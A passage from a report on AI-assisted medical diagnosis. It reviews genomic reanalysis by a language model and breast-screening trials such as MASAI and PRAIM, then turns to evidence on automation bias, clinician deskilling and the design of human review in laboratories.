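Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, meaning that someone outside the research team had already made them but they were missing from the records the team used. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the 376, with a plausible range of about 1.5% to 5%. The rediscoveries are good evidence that the model can find correct answers, since the team did not know them. They also show that a laboratory could save some expert time by keeping better records.

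The yield varied widely between groups. Ten of the 18 diagnoses came from 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, and only two came from 200 cases of sudden unexpected death in childhood, many of which may have no single genetic cause.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these diagnoses a simpler tool would have found. Public databases already listed several of the variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and a rule-based tool such as Talos might have flagged those for a few cents. One case would have been much harder for such a tool. In a patient with early psychosis, the model flagged a run of poor-quality variant calls on chromosome 22 and linked it to the patient's heart, immune and developmental problems. It suggested that part of the chromosome was missing, although the variant table listed no such deletion, and further sequencing confirmed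 the deletion.

The researchers did not measure false-positive workload, clinician time, cost or changes in care. If the model proposed one explanation per patient, reviewers had to consider about 21 explanations for each diagnosis and 34 for each new diagnosis, and at least two people had to read each explanation. A written argument with references probably takes longer to check than a row in a variant table, so these counts can't be compared directly with those for Talos or RENEW.

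Reviewers also saw the model's confidence score for each answer. In earlier tests on solved cases, the average score was about 86 when the model was consistently right and 42 when it was wrong or gave no answer, so the scores were useful for deciding what to read first. But they may also have influenced the reviewers' judgement. A reviewer who gave low-scoring candidates less attention could have missed correct ones, and the study would not have counted those misses. Laboratory confirmation protects against a false variant call, but people who might have seen the score still had to judge whether the variant explained the illness.

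Models released since the study, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind for life-science research, may find more diagnoses, but we can't tell from this study how many wrong explanations reviewers would have to read. Boston Children's still plans to measure time, cost, clinician effort and false positives (Spichak, 2026, *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*).

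## What have breast-screening trials shown about missed cancers and workload?

In Europe, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. This double reading takes twice the work of single reading and finds only slightly more cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

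Double reading also makes breast screening unusually well suited to testing how experts and software can share work, because a programme can drop the second reading of a mammogram and still have an expert look at it. Thousands of women go through the same routine, so researchers can randomise them in large numbers, and cancer registries record the cancers that appear later. Breast screening therefore has the strongest randomised evidence on sharing work between experts and software, and nearly all of it comes from one Swedish trial.

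### How MASAI divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 opted out. After a radiographer took the images, software randomly assigned the other 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The women and radiographers did not know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

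In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the images unaided before switching the marks on. They were also told to recall (invite back for more tests) any woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of that group.

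Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
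| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, found 20% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the software better as the trial went on, though chance could also explain the change.

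### Non-inferiority and the interval cancers

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Such trials test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fixed in advance. Researchers use this design when the new method has another advantage, which in MASAI was less work. Statistics can't determine how many more interval cancers are acceptable in return for fewer readings. The team set the margin at 20%, so it was prepared to accept up to a fifth more.

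The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the non-inferiority test. To show that AI reduced interval cancers, the whole confidence interval would have had to be below 1. The control group had 93 interval cancers, and the result is compatible with about 60 to 110 in the AI group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* therefore overstates the interval-cancer result in its title.

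The same caution applies to interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, of which there were 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. This is encouraging, but by a rough calculation the true ratio of AI to control could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.1, and Gommers and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive only.

Sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain. But the trial calculated it as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, and their importance depends on whether they needed to be found.

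### Every mammogram still had a reader

MASAI supports having one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms, but it did not test screening without a radiologist. The ASCO Post quotes Gommers as saying that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

In their safety analysis, Lång and colleagues listed the cancers found at each risk score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, which gives some idea of what the first reader contributed. The last column below is based on their figure of 50 readings an hour.

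| Risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about half an hour |
| 8–9 (one reader) | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 hours |
| 1–7 (one reader) | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | about 100 hours |

If the software had cleared every mammogram that scored 1 to 9, the programme would have missed 36 of the 244 cancers found (15%). Clearing only those that scored 1 to 7 would have missed six (2.5%), saved another 30,464 readings and spared 253 women a false alarm.

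A programme could reasonably decide that 100 hours of a radiologist's time is too much to find one cancer. But these figures come from looking back at one arm of the trial, and some of the women with low scores had reported symptoms, such as a lump. Radiologists in Malmö recall such women if they can't safely call the mammogram normal. A programme that left low-risk mammograms unread would need another way to identify these women.

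### Replacing one of two readers

Whereas the software in MASAI determined how many people read a mammogram, researchers in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested software as a substitute for one of the two readers. Two radiologists and the software read the mammograms of each of 55,581 women, so researchers could compare different pairings on the same images. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a score above a preset cut-off sent the mammogram to a consensus discussion, as a radiologist's suspicion would.

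*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus software found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. That met the study's test of non-inferiority, and recalls were 4% lower with the software. Because two people read every mammogram, the study couldn't show whether a radiologist would read differently if software were the only other reader.

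*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland that combined a live test with simulations. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. AI software called Mia then flagged 1,345 mammograms that they had cleared, and radiologists reviewed these again. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Finding each of these cancers required about 120 extra reviews, but 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds.

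The team also simulated dropping the second reader whenever the software and the first reader agreed that a mammogram was normal. With the extra reviews, this would have found 10.4% more cancers than double reading, with slightly fewer recalls. Without them, it would have saved more work and missed none of the cancers that double reading found. But there were only 106 such cancers, so by the rule of three the true loss could be nearly 3%.

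*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found similar results for Google's system on stored mammograms from five English NHS screening services. In a simulation, using the system as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The system's sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Both figures are far below MASAI's, but this study followed women for 39 months, and longer follow-up finds more cancers to count as missed, so sensitivities from different screening studies can't be compared directly.

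### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

The largest study is PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The 119 radiologists could open each examination in their usual viewer or in one with AI. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the AI viewer.

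The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

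Because radiologists chose when to use AI, the two groups of women were not comparable. The "normal" tag was visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then returned to their usual software for the difficult ones. Some pairs of radiologists also used AI far more than others. The team therefore had to replace its planned analysis with one that gave the most weight to examinations about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

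That correction more than doubled the gain in detection, to 17.6%, and turned a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall. The raw figures per 1,000 women were 6.4 cancers detected with AI and 6.0 without, and 44.5 recalls with AI and 38.4 without. After correction, detection was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were 37.4 and 38.3. The team checked its method by applying it to a comparison where AI could have had no effect, and the estimated effect was almost zero, as it should have been. Even so, accepting PRAIM's result requires trusting the statistical model, whereas MASAI's result comes from simple counts in randomised groups.

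### Leaving the lowest-risk mammograms unread

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among 154,891 tagged examinations, or about one in 7,700. The calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

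Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, have since tested the idea prospectively on 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Transpara software classified about two-thirds of examinations as low-risk, which the AI-supported strategy treated as normal without a human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. The programme therefore recalled about six more women without cancer for every extra cancer found.

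All of the increase in detection came from ordinary mammograms. On tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%. An overall gain in detection can also hide missed cancers, because better reading of the suspicious third might offset the cancers that the software cleared.

| Study | Arrangement tested | Design | Cancers per 1,000, with AI and without | Recalls | Workload |
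|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | One reader for scores 1–9, two for 10 | Randomised, 105,934 women | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.1% and 1.9% | 44% fewer readings |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Software replaces one of two readers | Paired, 55,581 women | 4.7 and 4.5 | 4% fewer | About half the initial readings |
| GEMINI, Scotland | Software replaces second reader if both see nothing; extra review of its other flags | Part live, part simulated, 10,889 women | 10.7 and 9.7 | 0.8% fewer | 19–31% fewer readings |
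| PRAIM, Germany | Two readers, one or both with AI | Observational, 461,818 women | 6.7 and 5.7 (corrected) | 3.7% and 3.8% (corrected) | No readings removed |
| Córdoba, Spain | Low-risk examinations unread, two readers for the rest | Prospective, 31,301 women | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% | 64% lower |

MASAI is the only randomised study in the table with published interval-cancer results. The evidence is therefore much better for removing the second reader than for leaving mammograms unread.

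### Did the extra cancers need finding?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery and other treatment that does not help her. The main worry is carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so.

In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, 23 in situ and 53 invasive. Of the 21 extra in situ cancers in the ducts, 12 were high-grade and none was low-grade, the kind least likely to become dangerous. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign that the software was finding cancers that matter. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 found in the AI group and 67 in the standard group. The number of tumours larger than 20 mm was nearly the same in both groups.

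With interval cancers included, 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the control group were diagnosed. Randomisation should have made the groups similar, so the AI group presumably did not start with 65 more cancers. Part of the difference may be chance. Otherwise, the software led to earlier diagnoses, which may help the patient, or found cancers that would never have been diagnosed without it. Later screening rounds should help distinguish between these last two explanations, because earlier diagnosis should leave fewer cancers to find in those rounds.

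PRAIM's results are more concerning. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but 60% of the extra cancers were in situ. Detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers could have been chance. Without interval-cancer figures, nobody can yet tell how many of the extra diagnoses helped patients.

### Readings, minutes and appointments

The 44% reduction in MASAI is in the number of readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings, but they estimated from the first 80,000 women's results that the difference between the groups equalled 4.6 months of work for one radiologist, assuming 50 readings an hour in both groups. The true time saving is probably smaller, because most of the readings avoided were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which are quick.

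In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. Leaving the 57% of examinations tagged as normal unread would therefore save only about 43% of the reading time. The tag may have made radiologists hurry, so the difference in reading times could be smaller in a programme that doesn't use one.

Meetings and appointments also take time. GEMINI's saving is 31% if one person reviews the software's extra flags, 25% if two do and 19% if three do. For every 1,000 women screened in Córdoba, the software saved roughly 1,300 readings, or about 25 hours at 50 readings an hour, but the clinic had to see seven more women for further tests. That may suit a programme short of radiologists to read images more than one with a long queue for biopsies.

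### One region, one product

MASAI tested only one AI product, on mammograms from one make of machine. 16 mostly experienced radiologists read them at a single unit in Malmö. Swedish radiologists recall few women, about 2% in the trial, compared with nearly 5% in Córdoba. A programme with less experienced readers, or one that recalls more women, could get a different result from the same software.

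The British studies show that local conditions can limit how well screening software works. In GEMINI, about 10% of the examinations that reached the software fell outside its approved use, so it did not read them, and the reported gains don't apply to those women. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted from those on the stored images, and the threshold needed recalibrating. Another programme would need to check MASAI's cut-off of 10 in the same way before adopting it.

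MASAI also doesn't show whether Transpara, the software it tested, works equally well for women of different ethnic backgrounds, because Swedish clinics don't routinely record ethnicity. Up to 35% of the invited population has an immigrant background, so the trial probably included many such women, but nobody can analyse their results separately. The study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups, which is reassuring about that product but may not apply to Transpara. MASAI did report results by breast density, and in extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

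Many Swedish regions have started to adopt AI-supported screening anyway, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Two larger research programmes should fill some of the gaps. EDITH, a British trial registered in November 2025, is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment planned to start in May 2026. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three groups: ordinary double reading, software in place of the second reader, and software that decides whether one or two people read each mammogram. At least one person will read every mammogram. Centres will use different products, and researchers will compare results by ethnicity.

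Two trials in Norway may show which part of the Swedish method produced the benefit. Radiologists in the Swedish trial, MASAI, saw the software's scores and marks while reading, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from the effect of choosing who gets a second reader. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a first trial, planned for about 140,000 women, in which radiologists don't see the software's results until they have flagged something suspicious. It began recruiting in November 2024. In a second trial, planned for 2026 with about 40,000 women, radiologists will see the results from the start.

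### What carries over to genomics

Genetics laboratories can't simply copy MASAI, because they seldom have a second person do the full analysis. In Pittsburgh, the director reviews the variants an analyst has selected but does not search the exome again, so replacing the analyst with software would remove the only full human analysis.

GEMINI's extra review is a better example to follow. A laboratory could let the analyst finish a case, run the software separately, and have someone review only the strong candidates that the analyst had not considered. This adds work, but it protects against missed diagnoses without relying on the software to rule out disease. The laboratory would also have to count the false leads, as GEMINI did.

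Leaving low-risk cases unread is harder to transfer to exome reading. At most screening visits, fewer than one in 100 women has cancer, and the software can pick out a large group in which radiologists find only one cancer in 5,000 mammograms. Patients who have their exomes read are already ill, and a substantial minority have a genetic cause that can be found. A sorting tool would therefore have to be far better than Transpara for an exome it marked negative to be as safe to leave unread as a mammogram that scored 5. Genome screening of healthy people is more like breast screening, and it carries a similar risk of overdiagnosis because some carriers of a harmful variant never become ill.

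A randomised trial in genetics would need fewer patients than MASAI, which needed 100,000 because interval cancers are so rare. If analysts missed a diagnosis in 5% of patients, a trial with the same 20% margin would need roughly 15,000. That would still take many laboratories, since the one in Pittsburgh read only 822 children's exomes between 2021 and 2024. It would be harder still to find out whom each method missed. Most missed breast cancers eventually cause symptoms and are recorded in a registry, but a missed genetic diagnosis can stay hidden for life. The trial would therefore have to pay for experts to reanalyse every negative case without knowing which method had been used.

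## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Every rule that sends a result to a person is based on the assumption that the person will improve it. But a reviewer may approve whatever the software produced, or overrule it when it was right. To find out whether review helps, researchers have to score people alone, the software alone, and the two together on the same cases. Many studies omit the score for the software alone, so they can show that doctors do better with the software, but not whether the software alone would do better still.

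### People, software and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. To compare different tasks, the team measured differences in standard deviations. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

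When people did better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known medical test, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Eight of the 50 had never used a large language model. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the true effect could be anywhere from 4 points worse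 to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but that figure comes from only three runs of the six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined.

Later trials found more benefit for doctors. The same group's *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024) tested decisions about care rather than diagnoses. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points among 92 physicians but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but that neither order clearly beat the AI alone.

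Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI. The team checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models are probably out of date.

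In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease, then saw an AI answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which was still below the software's accuracy alone: 87.5%, or 644 of 736 cases by the study's counts.

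The software was wrong in 92 cases, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of them, so they caught about a third of its errors. They were also wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the software was right, usually after starting with a wrong answer of their own. Review therefore resulted in 36 more wrong answers than releasing the software's answers unchecked would have. The system used a fairly weak model. With GPT-5, it answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, which would leave reviewers fewer errors to catch.

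The table adds two tasks from the 2024 pooled analysis and the physicians who used RareSeek-R1 to diagnose rare diseases.

| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Skin-disease questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Rare diseases, junior physicians | 37.6% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
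| Rare diseases, senior physicians | 57.6% | 58.2% | 67.0% |

People and software together outperformed either alone only where people alone did at least about as well as the software. As software improves, fewer reviewers will match it, unless they have information about the case that the software lacks.

### When the software is wrong

An average score can hide how reviewers perform on the cases the software gets wrong, which matter most for review. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested such cases directly. The researchers showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

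| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These results show strong automation bias, but they don't establish its exact size. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the team did not compare them with readings done without AI, so some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read anyway.

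In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammography cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI.

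False alarms did less harm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers kept good specificity when the software flagged something harmless. Experience may help more with false alarms than with missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated harmless findings as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the software flagged them as aneurysms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. An expert can examine a marked finding and reject it, but has no particular place to look when the software misses one.

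Automation bias is compatible with the good results from MASAI, because gains on the many cases the software gets right can outweigh losses on the few it gets wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), for example, pathologists corrected 477 of their own errors across 5,264 AI-assisted readings and abandoned a right diagnosis for the software's wrong one only 12 times. But the software was probably right in most of those readings, so the low count doesn't show how often pathologists resisted it when it was wrong.

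Doctors may also copy less in real consultations than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received AI-generated material about their patients with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison did not single out cases where the AI was wrong.

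### Do doctors lose skill when software helps them?

Reviewers can catch errors only if they can still do the work unaided. The most often cited evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible polyps. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

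The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop. The doctors were also still using AI on other patients, so they may have become used to waiting for the software's highlights without losing the ability to find polyps themselves.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

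| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. But their trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

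A temporary effect could still matter in a laboratory. If analysts use software for most cases and work unaided on the rest, they are in much the same position as the Polish doctors. The unaided cases may also be the ones the software can't handle.

### Is there direct evidence from genetics laboratories?

There is almost no evidence on whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. The closest study, *Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025), tested a tool that searches the literature on a gene and tabulates the patients and variants it finds. Eight analysts worked on unsolved rare-disease cases for an hour without the tool and, on another day, for an hour with it. Average time per case fell from 27.2 to 17.9 minutes, and the analysts read more papers. They always used the tool second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

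The study did not measure whether analysts caught the tool's mistakes. In a separate test, only 77% of the tool's entries for how a variant was inherited were correct. An analyst who accepted a wrong entry might count a variant as new in a child when the child inherited it from a healthy parent.

Twede and colleagues also compared the tool's output with a table compiled by hand and found 470 persistent disagreements. Analysts who didn't know which answer came from which source sided with the tool in half of them. When two analysts judged the same disagreement independently, they reached the same answer only 61% of the time. Checking extracted evidence is therefore difficult even for specialists who are looking for mistakes, and one reviewer's verdict may not be enough to resolve a disagreement.

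For molecular pathology, the nearest evidence concerns a step before sequencing. A tumour laboratory needs to know what share of the cells in a sample are cancerous, because if the share is low, a variant can be too diluted to detect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate this share on 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI estimates. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate.

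Experts reviewed half the images under a time limit. The limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved further toward the software's number. A laboratory that shortens review times because it has good software may therefore weaken the reviews it still carries out. Experts with more professional experience relied on the software less.

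### One error every ten working days

If software is wrong about one result in 500 and a reviewer checks 50 results a day, the reviewer will see an error about once every ten working days. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.8% of the time. Missed errors may never be discovered, so the reviewer gets little feedback.

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, raises this problem for breast screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 0.4% of screened women in North America have cancer. Even if software removed half the mammograms, all of them normal, only 0.8% of the remaining women would have it. Cancer would therefore still be rare among the mammograms people review, unless the software could remove many more normal ones.

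Machine errors are more common in most experiments than in routine work. The suggestions in the 2023 mammography study were wrong for 12 of the last 40 cases, and the software in the skin-disease study was wrong for one question in eight. Reviewers who see an error every few minutes have reason to stay alert, so they probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in routine work.

When software errors are rare, a reviewer can also add more errors than they remove. If the software gets one result in 500 wrong and a reviewer wrongly changes one correct result in 200, the reviewer will add two or three errors for each one the software makes. The reports would then be less accurate on average, even if the reviewer caught every software error. Laboratories can guard against this by requiring a second opinion before anyone overrules a result that the software rates as near certain.

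### Judging the case before seeing the answer

Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the software's answer can't have copied it, but they may still abandon their own judgement afterwards. Both the skin-disease and tumour-cell studies used this order. In the skin-disease study, the physicians were initially right in 48 cases where the software was wrong, but abandoned the correct answer in 17 of them. *From Tool to Teammate* compared this order with showing the software's answer first, and clinicians improved under both. The evidence doesn't support relying on order alone to prevent automation bias.

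If reviewers judge each case before seeing the software's answer, the laboratory has a record of disagreements. In the skin-disease study, exactly one of the two answers was right in 219 of the 736 cases, and the software gave the right one in 171 of those. A laboratory could send disagreements to a second expert instead of letting the first reviewer decide whether to change their answer. But on those figures, at least 30% of cases would need a second expert, and the first reviewer would have to do the full analysis every time. This approach makes most sense for results that could lead to serious harm.

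### What should the reviewer see?

Hiding the software's confidence scores from reviewers might keep high scores from discouraging careful checking, but there is little evidence for doing so. Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis that showing confidence made no significant difference on average, though a low score might prompt closer checking and a high one might discourage it. The Boston reanalysis study can't settle the question because its reviewers saw the scores. A laboratory can still use the scores to choose cases for review without showing them to the reviewer.

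In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, hiding potentially harmful answers reduced the damage from automation bias but increased false negatives.

Showing the evidence behind an answer has mixed results. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the citations supported each AI answer.

| Physician's starting point | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
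|---|---|---|
| Wrong, software right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right, software wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Convincing citations helped physicians accept good advice but made them worse at rejecting bad advice. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and physicians who already believed the answer may have been more likely to call its citations supportive. Still, citations seemed to support the software's answer in nearly half the cases where it was wrong and the physician had been right, so citations don't guarantee that an answer is correct.

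Other explanations have similar limits. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy even when visual explanations accompanied it. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers, while the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. But the newer finding is exploratory, and explanations could raise average accuracy while making people worse at resisting wrong advice.

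In the studies by Jabbour and Chanda, the reviewer saw the explanation together with a verdict. Researchers have hardly tested whether showing evidence without a verdict helps people catch errors. The Evidence Aggregator, for example, lists published patients and variants and leaves the analyst to interpret the evidence and classify the variant in the current case. Wrong entries in its table could mislead the analyst, but checking an entry against the original paper is easier than working out why a model called a variant pathogenic.

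### Planting known errors

A laboratory could deliberately add wrong results to the reviewer's queue, as airport security does by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. One planted error a day would raise the error rate in the earlier example from one in 500 to about one in 46. The laboratory would also have about 250 known errors a year, enough to estimate the share of errors its reviewers catch to within about five percentage points. With only the 25 real errors, the estimate could be off by about 16 points, even if the laboratory found them all.

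The argument for planting errors is good, but direct evidence from diagnostic laboratories is lacking. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as a harmful variant classified as benign because the software missed a key paper. If they were too obvious, reviewers might learn to spot them, and the measured catch rate would be too high. The laboratory would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before sending out any report.

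### Giving people the cases they do better

The pooled analyses suggest sending people only the cases where they outperform the software. But only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

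In genetics, work could be divided between analysts and software according to which has the relevant information. The Pittsburgh laboratory resolved the boy's case with his father's DNA, which the software did not have. An analyst who can request a relative's sample, question the referring doctor or recognise a symptom missing from the record can add something however good the software becomes. If analysts see only the software's inputs and its proposed class, they may well resemble the physicians who introduced more errors than they corrected.

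The drawback is that analysts see mostly hard cases and get little practice on ordinary ones. Random audits would give them some of that practice.

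## Which results go to a person because of ethical or political stakes?

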